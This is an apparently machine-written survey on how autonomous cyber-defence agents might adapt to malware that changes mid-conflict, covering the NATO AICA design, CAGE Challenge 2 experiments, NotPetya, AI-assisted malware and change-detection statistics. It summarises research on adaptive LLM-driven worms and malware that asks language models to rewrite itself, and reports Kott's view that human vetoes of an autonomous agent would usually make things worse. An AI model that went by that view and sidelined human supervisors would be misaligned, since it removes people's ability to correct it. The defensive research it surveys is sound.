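# Online adaptation of autonomous cyber-defence agents to malware that changes during a conflict

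## What is an autonomous cyber-defence agent, and why should it learn in the field?

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that watches a computer or network for signs of intrusion, chooses a response and carries it out without waiting for a person. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, calls such an agent "a doer, not merely a watcher". Most security products compare files and traffic with known signatures, raise alerts and sometimes quarantine a suspicious program, but leave human staff to plan a longer response and repair the damage.

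The idea owes much of its present form to a NATO research group, IST-152, which between 2016 and 2019 worked out what such an agent would need and named it the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. The group deliberately started from a narrow case. A single vehicle, vessel or drone carries several computers, and malware (hostile software) has already got into at least one of them. The enemy is jamming the radio, or the crew are keeping radio silence, so nobody can send the machine's logs to an operations centre for specialists to diagnose. The crew, if there is one, has other work to do and probably lacks the skill. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, conclude that software on the platform has to do the defending. They expect it to find and defeat malware that has got in, but not to keep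 malware out.

The same isolation is a reason for the agent to learn in the field, because a vehicle that cannot reach its specialists also cannot download updates. The group argued that the agent should learn both before and during deployment, since enemy malware and its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs, the attacker's habitual ways of working) change quickly. In an office or factory with working links, new signatures can come from outside, so the case for learning depends more on speed, and Kott wants responses within seconds or less. Opponents may also be becoming more independent. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that the Army was seeking attack agents that find targets and copy themselves to nearby machines with little human oversight.

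An autonomous agent may delete the wrong program or disable a computer that the mission needs. Kott and his co-authors accept that no design removes this risk, and they weigh it against the death or destruction that an unopposed attack could cause. In a hospital or an office, by contrast, an outage may be worse than a slow intrusion. Kott thinks that a human supervisor who vetoed the agent's actions mid-fight would usually make things worse, because events are too fast and too many for a person to follow. He would have people adjust the agent's goals and training examples instead. He bases this argument on an analogy with self-driving cars, not on an experiment.

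### Five functions and one small intrusion

Kott and colleagues divide the agent's work into five functions:

- **Sensing** gathers data from the system and from the agent itself, and works out what condition the system is in.
- **Planning** draws up possible responses and selects one that fits the agent's goals and the limits of the equipment.
- **Acting** carries out the plan, checks whether each step worked and adjusts it if not.
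- **Collaborating** exchanges warnings and plans with other agents, a command centre or a human operator, when communication is possible and safe.
- **Learning** uses experience to improve the other four.

Their own scenario illustrates most of these. Infected maintenance equipment passes malware to a vehicle's management system, and the malware starts probing the other onboard computers. The agent on the management system detects the probing and warns neighbouring agents. When a configuration file on a second system then changes outside scheduled maintenance, the agent on the radio system, already on alert, makes its host refuse any configuration change that lacks the special privileges of a recovery procedure, so the malware cannot take over the radio. The agents stop the malware using only the knowledge they started with, without any learning.

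The terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and favouring those that earn more reward, help explain what learning would add. A second scenario, from *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019), provides examples. It follows one defender through about 28 seconds of a hypothetical attack. Malware enters the defender's device unnoticed at 0.1 seconds. At 0.2 seconds it starts to operate, and the defender detects suspicious activity. The defender asks its command centre for instructions, gets no reply, asks two neighbouring agents, and stops waiting at 10 seconds. At 12 seconds it diverts the malware into a honeypot, a sealed imitation system where the defender can watch it without further damage.

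The **state** is the true condition of the device, meaning whether malware is running and how much control it has. The defender never sees the state, only **observations** such as alerts and log entries. Specialists call this partial observability. At 0.1 seconds, for example, the state changed but the observations did not. The **actions** are what the defender can do, which here means asking for help, waiting or diverting the malware. A **reward** is a number that scores the outcome. De Lucia and his co-authors suggest a positive reward for defeating the malware. They also warn that a false alarm can cut off essential communication, so a sensible designer would subtract something for false alarms. The **policy** is the rule that picks the next action from what the defender has observed and done so far. Part of a policy might be "if an alert looks serious and nobody answers within ten seconds,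 divert the suspect program". Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process. Its central part is T(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the system moves to state s′ and produces observation o when the defender takes action a in state s. If the attacker is treated as part of the defender's environment, T depends on the attacker's behaviour. New malware then changes T even when the network stays the same, and an old policy still selects the actions that suited the old T. A problem in which these probabilities change over time is called non-stationary.

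### The learning cycle, and what the sketch leaves out

Kott and colleagues describe learning as a loop. The agent has some knowledge, uses it to act, and records what it did and what it then observed. From this record it works out how its knowledge ought to change, makes the change, and starts again. It stores experience in short chunks, or episodes, each a sequence of actions a and observations e with a value V for the situation at the end:

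E = ({(a₁, e₁), (a₂, e₂), …}, V)

In one example, the agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it, confirms it is gone, waits, and then sees traffic to the enemy's control server. The episode gets a value of −0.09.

The simplest way to use such a store is case-based reasoning, which means finding a past case like the present one and doing what worked then. Suppose the agent has just taken actions a13 and a76 and needs a plan expected to lead to a situation worth at least 0.75. It finds the stored episode a13, a76, a06, a52, with V = 0.83. The first two actions match what it has just done and 0.83 exceeds 0.75, so it carries out the remaining actions, a06 and then a52. The agent can also use the store to check a plan from elsewhere, such as predicting a value of 0.83 if a separate planning module proposes a06 and then a52.

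Kott and his co-authors describe this illustration as highly simplified and note that it leaves out observations and imperfect matches. Both omissions matter here. The lookup compares only actions, but a defender might open with a13 and a76 against two quite different attacks. Exact matches will also be rare in a system with thousands of possible actions and observations, so the agent needs some measure of how similar two episodes are. Even then, the closest stored episode may be a poor guide, especially when malware has changed its methods. A value of 0.83 also does not mean that the plan usually works, because it may record a single lucky occasion.

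In the sketch, a "state assessor" assigns the values. The only method offered is for experts to give each kind of observation a number for how strongly it indicates enemy activity, then to add up the numbers. The authors call this not really workable. It also yields only negative values, so it could have produced the −0.09 but not the 0.83 on which the worked case depends. An agent alone on a jammed vehicle would need a scoring rule that distinguishes an attack that has ended from one that has gone quiet, and the sketch does not supply one.

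A second sketch replaces the store with a neural network that takes the latest actions and observations as input and outputs a value for each action the agent could take next. In the example, the three available actions score 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, and the agent takes the third. This is close to Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation without first building a model of how the system behaves. Kott and colleagues lean towards such methods because they think it extremely unlikely that anyone could write down T in enough detail for a real computer network. A trained network seems to avoid the matching problem because it returns an answer for any input, though that answer may be worthless if the input is unlike anything in training. The network also still needs a source for the values it learns from.

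The group set a test for adaptive learning in the second phase of its development roadmap. After a significant change in the malware's behaviour or techniques, the prototype should bring the defended system back to acceptable performance "in a few self-learning attempts". The group gave no numbers for "few", "significant" or "acceptable", so the test could be applied leniently. It is still demanding, because it rules out any learner that needs thousands of lost engagements before it improves. The group left open how much an agent should learn during a mission, from nothing to everything.

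They allowed about three years for that phase, after two for basic planning. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) put daily military use at least 10 to 15 years away. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first prototype, from 2021, could respond to an attack that something else had flagged, and leaves automated reasoning to future work. Evidence about learning has to come from simulations.

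### CAGE Challenge 2

The most relevant simulation here is CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition that ran from April to July 2022. The TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022) invited researchers to build a defender for a small network in CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, an open-source simulator for training attacking and defending agents. TTCP is a defence-research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Researchers were still using the challenge in 2026.

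The network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 machines in three subnets, or sections. The first holds five user computers, the second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third holds three operational computers and the operational server, on which the factory depends. Firewalls stop the user computers from connecting directly to the third subnet, so an attacker has to go through the second. The attacker begins each episode with full control, or root access, on one user computer, and the defender cannot remove it from that computer. To spread, it finds machines, looks for services running on them, exploits a weakness and raises its privileges to root. Once it has root on the operational server, it can disrupt the factory.

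At each time step the defender picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, doing nothing and monitoring the whole network, need no target. The other 143 each apply one of eleven commands to one of the 13 machines. *Analyse* inspects the machine closely, eight *Decoy* commands set up different kinds of fake service, *Remove* evicts an attacker that has not yet gained root, and *Restore* evicts it even if it has. Placing a decoy takes one step, and the attacker usually needs at least two to recognise it as fake.

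Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defender's reward at each step as

R = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" are the numbers of hosts and servers on which the attacker has root, and the −1 excludes the foothold that the defender cannot remove. The second-to-last term is 1 if the defender used *Restore* on that step, and the last term is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server on that step. Otherwise, each is 0. The best possible score is therefore zero. An attacker with root on one extra user computer and one enterprise server lowers the score by 1.1 points per step. Restoring the server lowers the score by 1 point once but prevents the loss of 1 point on every later step, provided the attacker stays out.

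There are two scripted attackers. B-line is given the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without it and tries to gain root on every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, to test whether the defender reacts when there is no attack. The organisers ran each pairing of defender and script for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps).

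Hierarchical defenders did best overall. These contain several specialist policies and a selector that identifies the attacker and hands control to the matching one. One hierarchical defender averaged about −14 against B-line over 100 steps, equal to the penalty for one disruption and four restorations, and about −17 against Meander. A defender with a single policy averaged about −54 and −29. Kiely and colleagues explain that a single policy trained against one attacker does badly against others, while one trained against all of them loses some skill against each.

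*CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports faults in the original simulator. Some defensive actions did not work as described, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and on some machines the defender's observations missed successful attacks. A defender's score could therefore partly reflect adaptation to these faults, and scores from the original and corrected versions are not strictly comparable.

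A larger problem for studying learning in the field is that the competition rewarded recognising which of two familiar attackers was present, and neither script ever changes its methods. Later researchers added a third attacker, RedSwitch, which begins as Meander and turns into B-line after a random number of steps. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside the original pair. With RedSwitch, the defender has to cope with a change in the middle of an episode, but it can still train against both attackers beforehand.

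## How does malware change during a conflict, and what does that cost a defender trained beforehand?

RedSwitch only switches between familiar scripts. In a real conflict, malware can change in four ways. Its code can look different while doing the same work. The people behind it can change their TTPs. They can acquire new capabilities, such as an exploit (a technique that turns a software flaw into access). They can also change their aim, for example from stealing data to destroying it.

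### What each change breaks

The function T(s′, o | s, a) hides the differences between these changes, because it folds the attacker into the environment. Let b be an action of the attacker, B the set of actions open to the attacker, and α(b | s) the probability that the attacker chooses b in state s. Real attackers also act on memory and guesswork, which this simple version ignores. T then splits into

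T(s′, o | s, a) = Σ α(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b) × O(o | s′, a, b), summed over every b in B

Here P is the probability that the two sides' actions move the network to state s′, and O is the probability that the defender then observes o.

A new appearance changes O. The malware does the same things to the network, but they no longer trigger the usual alert. The defender still has the right response to each state but has trouble telling which state it is in.

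New TTPs change α. The attacker can still take the same actions but chooses among them differently, so a defender that has learned to expect probing before a break-in may wait for probing that never happens.

New capabilities enlarge B. This is worse for the defender, because its experience includes nothing about how often the attacker will use the added actions, what those actions do, or what they look like in the logs. It cannot work these out by reweighting what it already knows.

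A new aim also changes α, since an attacker that wants to sabotage a network behaves differently once inside from one that wants to steal data. It can also make the defender's reward wrong. CAGE Challenge 2 penalises the defender far less for a captured user computer than for a disruption of the operational server. Those penalties make sense if the attacker uses user computers to reach more important machines. If the attacker intends to wipe every machine, each captured computer will soon be lost, yet a defender that maximises the old reward will readily give it up. More experience will not correct this, because the agent scores that experience with the same wrong penalties.

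The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how fast each kind of change happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mandiant Unveils Russian GRU's Cyber Playbook Against Ukraine* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found several groups following the same sequence through six phases of the war. They got in, relied on tools already on the victim's system, spread, and only then released malware such as a wiper (a program that destroys data) or ransomware. A defender that recognised the sequence would probably have stayed useful longer than one that recognised the malware files.

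TTPs do change, though. In October 2022 Sandworm, a group that works for Russian military intelligence, disrupted part of Ukraine's power grid using a program that was already on the industrial control system. Mandiant considered this a significant shift for the group, according to Industrial Cyber's *Russia-backed Sandworm hackers disrupt Ukraine power grid using novel OT attack techniques*. It thought the industrial part of the attack might have taken as little as two months to develop, according to Industrial News' *Sandworm unveiled as October 2022 Ukraine infrastructure hackers*. Two months is plenty of time to retrain a defender in a laboratory if somebody anticipates the new method, but the first victim does not have that time.

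### NotPetya and the attacker's aim

On 27 June 2017, malware began encrypting Windows computers around the world and displaying a ransom note. CISA's *Multiple Petya Ransomware Infections Reported* (2017), an early alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, treated it as Petya, a known ransomware family. The security company Kaspersky also reported ransomware at first, but a day later it added a correction to its *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017), saying that the attackers could not decrypt a victim's disk even if the victim paid.

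A criminal who sells decryption needs to match each victim with the right key. The new variant, NotPetya, showed each victim an identifier, but CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) reports no evidence that the identifier was related to the key. CISA concluded that the malware behaved more like a destructive program than ransomware, and the US government later attributed it to the Russian military. *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* called the ransom note a lure for the media.

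The Danish shipping company Maersk was among the victims. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the timing. Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded an infected update to its tax software on 22 June, and the malware lay dormant for five days. Once triggered, it spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and disabled the company's global computer systems in about an hour. Staff and outside experts needed three days to fully understand what it did. Maersk replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, at a total cost of about $350 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reach $10 billion.

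NotPetya's makers disguised it as familiar malware but meant it to destroy from the beginning, so its aim did not change during the outbreak. The effect on a defender trained on the earlier Petya is still much the same as if it had, because the defender assigns the wrong value to what is happening based on past experience.

Learning during the attack would probably not have helped. The evidence of the malware's true aim was in its encryption code, and specialists had to take the program apart to find it. An agent watching alerts and logs would have seen computers being encrypted, as it would with ransomware. Seven minutes is also very little time to revise a theory of the opponent. An agent told beforehand to treat any mass encryption as permanent loss would have done better, without needing to identify the aim. Earlier detection would also have helped. Working with hindsight, Idaho National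 Laboratory counted 102 signs that the attack could have left before the trigger, and thought people had a better than usual chance of noticing about 20 of them.

Attacks on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 look more like a real change of aim. CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency team, found that the attackers' servers and traffic overlapped heavily with those of a group known to other investigators as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly attributed a destructive attack to it before. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that the attackers used a route nobody had previously observed, through a private mobile-data network. A defender trained on the group's published history would therefore have expected neither the destruction nor this route.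 But the attribution is inferred from shared infrastructure, and the group's public record may omit much of what it has done.

### What attackers use, and what researchers have built

Language models could make all of this faster. Grouping laboratory demonstrations with real attacks makes it easy to overstate the evidence, so the two are best considered separately.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November 2025, lists five malware families with new AI features and marks each as experimental or as seen in real operations. Four of them call a language model while running:

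| Malware | What the language model does | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid recognition | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes the scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect documents and system details | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches an infected machine for passwords and similar secrets | Seen in operations |

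One version of PROMPTFLUX asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite all of the malware's code every hour, which would have changed its appearance very rapidly. However, Google found the self-modification feature switched off in the code it examined and judged that the malware could not yet compromise a victim. The Russian state group APT28 did use another program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine, and Google called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL's requests to the model were fixed, so the wording of the resulting commands could vary but the task stayed the same. A defender that looked for bulk copying of documents would therefore have had no new behaviour to learn.

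Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two malware families, used against Ukrainian organisations, that contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. One of them checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. This again changes only the malware's appearance, whereas PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, can also change its behaviour. It sends a description of the screen to Gemini and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns, so its next action depends on Gemini's response to what is on the screen. Google also found criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which it believed they had developed with AI. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them.

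In September, Google had not yet seen anyone run an attack on real targets autonomously from start to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reported the discovery of a system that examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that had not yet installed them, with no person directing each step. The server that held the system also contained stolen data, but Google did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers were using or testing several frameworks that adjust their tactics based on results.

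Attackers now use adaptive software outside the laboratory, but their methods may still be familiar to defenders. Google's chief threat analyst told reporters that attackers mostly still target known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. Matthews also notes that the tools often left recognisable traces and that some of their exploits did not work.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to move onto another system. The company describes this as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells quick defences and counts only intrusions that its own staff observe, so the average may not apply to a naval vessel or a power station. The average also doesn't show whether attackers changed their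 methods, since an attacker who repeated one old method could be just as fast. It does suggest roughly how long an agent has to learn from an intrusion and still confine it to one machine, which is less than half an hour on average.

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so patching the flaws those exploits target stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, describes a worm that uses a small language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

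By Guan and colleagues' own counts, the worm exploited 70% of the network (23.1 out of 33), although they report 73.8%. The higher figure seems to be the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 out of 31.3). Their figure for copying, 61.8%, does match their counts (20.4 out of 33).

The worm also gained capabilities after its makers finished it, so B, in the notation above, grew during the attack. The researchers set up three machines with flaws that became public only after the language model's training ended, and let the worm read the published advisories. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on those machines.

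The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and the network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defender. Only 44% of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most of the others failed because the model wrote faulty code, and the worm compensated by retrying from many infected machines. On a defended network, each failure would have given the defender a chance to notice the worm. The experiment therefore shows that the worm can adapt to its targets, but not whether it could adapt to a defender that responds. The main runs also supplied the model from a shared pool of processors, which may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it otherwise would. In a separate test, the worm installed the whole model on a captured machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

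An outside assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), calls the study stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that isolating machines, revoking passwords and patching still cut the worm's paths. A laboratory test by Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that model size is a further constraint. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, one very large model directed copying across all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but it ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to hold it. None of the other freely available models Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without the large model's help.

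### Giving the attacker two new actions

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) measures how a change affects a defender that has already learned its policy, which none of the work above does. In CAGE Challenge 2, it takes two strong defenders trained against B-line and Meander and gives the attacker two extra actions.

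Denial of service floods a machine with traffic. The attacker cannot advance on a machine while flooding it, so the main use of flooding is to distract the defender. Flooding is a new capability, so it adds to B. A stealthy exploit replaces the ordinary one and reduces routine monitoring's chance of detecting the break-in from 95% to 10%. This exploit is formally a new capability too, but most of its effect is on O, because it gives the attacker the same access while triggering far fewer alerts.

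B-line and Meander have no instructions for using either action, so the researchers had to train a new attacker to find out how much damage the actions might do. The obvious method is to reward the attacker for the points the defender loses, excluding the penalty for restoring a machine. This gives the attacker little guidance because the large reward comes only after a long sequence of correct moves, and an attacker that never completes the sequence can't learn that it leads to a reward.

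Potteiger and colleagues therefore paid the attacker for progress. They used a behaviour tree, a structure from robotics that divides a task into subtasks and keeps track of which one is under way. Theirs has four parts:

1. Flood at least three of the 13 machines. This part applies only when the attacker has denial of service.
2. Move from the user subnet to a server in the enterprise subnet.
3. Move from there to the operational server.
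4. Disrupt the operational server, and keep disrupting it.

At each step, the tree checks the subtasks that are currently relevant, and the attacker's reward is the sum of the rewards for those subtasks. The attacker receives one amount when a subtask changes status, for instance on completion, and another for keeping a subtask completed. In the full version, the attacker's policy also receives the current part of the tree as an input, so it can behave differently when flooding than when advancing. A simpler version has the same rewards without that input.

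The researchers trained each attacker four times against each defender and kept the best result. They then ran 1,000 episodes and recorded attacker success, the proportion of time steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server. B-line and Meander scored zero against both defenders. The trained attackers did much better:

| Defender | New actions | Paid with the CAGE penalties | Paid for progress | Paid for progress, and given the stage |
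|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | None | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | Denial of service | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | Stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | Both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | Denial of service | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| KEEP | Stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | Both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni, which won the original competition, is a hierarchical defender that uses a hand-written rule to select its policy. The first row of the table shows that an attacker with no new actions could disrupt the server on 66% of steps. CardiffUni was therefore already brittle, but tests against the two scripts had not revealed it. The rule may select an unsuitable policy because a trained attacker resembles neither script, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Either way, the new actions hardly matter for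 CardiffUni. If the researchers had tested it only with those actions, they might have blamed novelty for an existing weakness.

KEEP is a newer defender that represents the network as a graph to handle different layouts. The trained attacker never disrupted the server with the original actions but did so on 43% to 71% of steps with the new ones, so in this case the added capabilities account for the failure.

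The results also suggest that the trained attackers are not the best possible ones. An extra action cannot make the best possible attacker do worse, because it can leave the action unused. Yet success against CardiffUni fell from 0.66 to 0.61 when the attacker gained denial of service. This is probably because the behaviour tree rewards flooding three machines first, whether or not this helps, though chance differences between training runs could also play a part. A better attacker might do more damage than the table shows.

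### Retraining the defender

The second half of the experiment retrained KEEP against a mixture of the full trained attacker, B-line and Meander. The researchers left out CardiffUni because its hand-written rule did not fit the training method, so the defender with the more basic weakness never got the remedy. These are KEEP's average scores per episode:

| New actions | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after | B-line, after (−14.9 before) | Meander, after (−16.8 before) |
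|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

Against both new actions, retraining raised the score from −894.1 to −39.7 and cut attacker success from 0.63 to zero. With the stealthy exploit alone, the attacker still disrupted the server on 8% of steps after retraining. Before retraining, the stealthy exploit had also done more damage than denial of service, which suggests that losing sight of the attacker hurts this defender more than facing an extra form of disruption.

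Potteiger and colleagues describe the loss against the two old attackers as marginal. It is small next to the gain of 854 points, but larger relative to KEEP's earlier performance. KEEP's penalty against B-line grew by 19% in the mildest case and by 67% in the worst, from −14.9 to −24.9. Against Meander it grew by between 12% and 29%. Attacker success stayed at zero in all of these tests, so the extra penalty probably came from restoring machines more often or removing intruders more slowly. A defender that gets few alerts has reason to restore machines on weak evidence, which would explain why the stealthy exploit produced the worst result against B-line, but this is a guess. The losses occurred even though the retraining included B-line and Meander. A defender retrained on the new attacker alone might have lost much more of its old skill, but the experiment does not include one.

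A more serious gap is that KEEP faced the same trained attacker in the final test as in retraining. The paper does not report training a second attacker against the improved defender, so it is unclear whether KEEP had become harder to beat in general or had only learned to beat this attacker. CardiffUni's record gives reason to suspect the latter, since it also looked excellent against the attackers it had trained on.

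Co-training would address this by repeating the cycle, so that attacker and defender each keep learning against the other's latest policy. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier examples by Kunz and colleagues in 2022 and Makarem and colleagues in 2026, in which the attacker's set of actions stayed the same throughout. They also cite an argument by Hicks and colleagues in 2026 that fixed attackers produce brittle defenders. Potteiger and colleagues add actions but, in their reported results, complete the cycle only once. Co-training can also go in circles, with each side forgetting how to beat opponents from several rounds ago.

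Even with many more rounds, this would be preparation for an attack rather than learning during one. The researchers knew what the new actions were, wrote them into the simulator and designed a behaviour tree around them by hand, which they acknowledge takes expertise. Training one attacker once then took 500 rounds of 25 episodes with 100 steps each, or 1.25 million simulated steps, and they did four such runs before choosing an attacker for retraining. At one step per second on a live network, a single run would last more than 14 days and include 12,500 episodes, whereas the NATO group's test allowed only a few attempts. A laboratory that had captured and understood a new exploit could use this method to prepare an improved defender for the next mission, but a vehicle facing that exploit for the first time with its radio jammed would still be running the defender that scored −894.1.

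## How can an agent notice that its opponent has changed?

An agent cut off from its specialists must use its own alerts and logs to detect that its opponent has changed. These are noisy even when nothing new is happening, so two alerts in a row may be due to a new kind of attack or to chance. If the agent reacts to every such pair, it will keep restoring healthy machines, but if it waits until it is certain, the attacker will have time to spread.

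### Weighing delay against false alarms

The standard statistical tool for this problem is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule for updating the total W when observation x arrives:

new W = max(0, old W + ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of observation x before the change, and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. An observation raises the total if it is more likely after the change than before, and lowers it if it is less likely. The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

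Suppose alerts normally arrive on 5% of steps, and on 30% after the attacker changes its methods. An alert adds ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79 to the total, and a step without one adds ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31. Starting from zero, two alerts bring the total to 3.58, a step without an alert lowers it to 3.27, and a third alert raises it to 5.06. With a threshold of 5, the agent raises the alarm on that fourth step.

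Detection usually takes longer. After the change, the total rises by an average of 0.30 × 1.79 − 0.70 × 0.31 = 0.32 per step, and dividing the threshold of 5 by this rate gives an expected delay of roughly 15 steps. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) justifies the division and adds a small correction, because the last alert usually takes the total somewhat past the threshold. If a step lasts a minute, 15 steps is about half the 29 minutes that criminal intruders took on average in 2025 to move to another system.

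Before the change, the total falls by an average of 0.20 per step, so it needs a floor at zero. Without one, the total would be about −200 after 1,000 ordinary steps. If the opponent then changed, the total would take more than 600 steps to get back to zero.

The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a simple guarantee: with a threshold of h, the average time to a false alarm is at least e to the power h. For the example, this gives:

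| Threshold | Expected delay after the change | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 9 steps | At least 20 steps |
| 5 | About 15 steps | At least 148 steps |
| 8 | About 25 steps | At least 2,980 steps |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 adds about ten steps of delay but makes the guaranteed interval between false alarms 20 times as long. This is worthwhile if an intruder needs hours to do serious damage, but not if it needs only 20 steps. The trade-off also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an attacker who knows the tolerated false-alarm rate can make the delay grow in proportion to the interval between false alarms.

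A similar trade-off appears on more realistic networks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared several defenders on a cyber range, a practice network, with simulated users at some of the machines. The most aggressive learned defender lost the fewest points to the attacker but the most to its own defensive actions. A more lenient version sometimes let the attacker into the users' part of the network, yet it had the best overall score because it lost fewer points to its own actions. The ranking depends on how the researchers weighted intrusion against disruption, and a power station's operators might weight them very differently.

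Xie and colleagues cite proofs that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any given false-alarm rate. But the proofs assume that the designer knows both f₀ and f₁, and nobody knows f₁ for a future attack. In the example, the total rises on average only if the new alert rate exceeds about 15%, so if alerts double from 5% to 10%, the total still falls on average. A detector designed for 10% would detect this change, but at a threshold of 5 the same division gives a delay of about 240 steps.

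A change can also make alerts rarer. The stealthy exploit that Potteiger and colleagues gave their attacker triggers far fewer alerts, so a total that responds only to extra alerts would miss it. The agent could keep a second total that rises when alerts become rarer. However, the absence of alerts is weak evidence if they were already rare. If alerts came on 5% of steps and then stop completely, each step without one adds only ln(1/0.95) = 0.05, so the second total needs nearly 100 steps to reach 5.

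The simple calculation also treats every step as independent, but on a real network one scan may set off a burst of alerts. Whether an observation is unusual also depends on what the agent has just done. An agent that has just placed several decoys should expect more alerts, because decoys are meant to produce them.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

An agent can also learn what normally follows each action and treat anything else as suspicious, which avoids having to guess f₁. Specialists call this out-of-distribution detection, because it looks for data from outside the distribution on which the agent trained.

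*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes such a monitor for CAGE Challenge 2. The defender is "neurosymbolic" because it combines neural networks with explicit rules. "Normal" here means the network as the defender usually observes it while fighting a familiar attacker, so it includes attacks.

The researchers ran their defender against two attackers, B-line and Meander, for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, which took almost 27 hours per attacker. At every step they recorded the observed condition of the network, the defender's action and the condition that followed. Each condition is a string of 52 bits, four for each of the 13 machines, that describes the activity on the machine and how far the attacker has compromised it. They then built one model per attacker, a probabilistic neural network that works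 much like a table of counts. Given a condition and an action, the model returns every condition that followed them in training and how often each one did. If the condition that now follows is not among them, or its frequency is below a chosen cutoff, the monitor raises an alarm.

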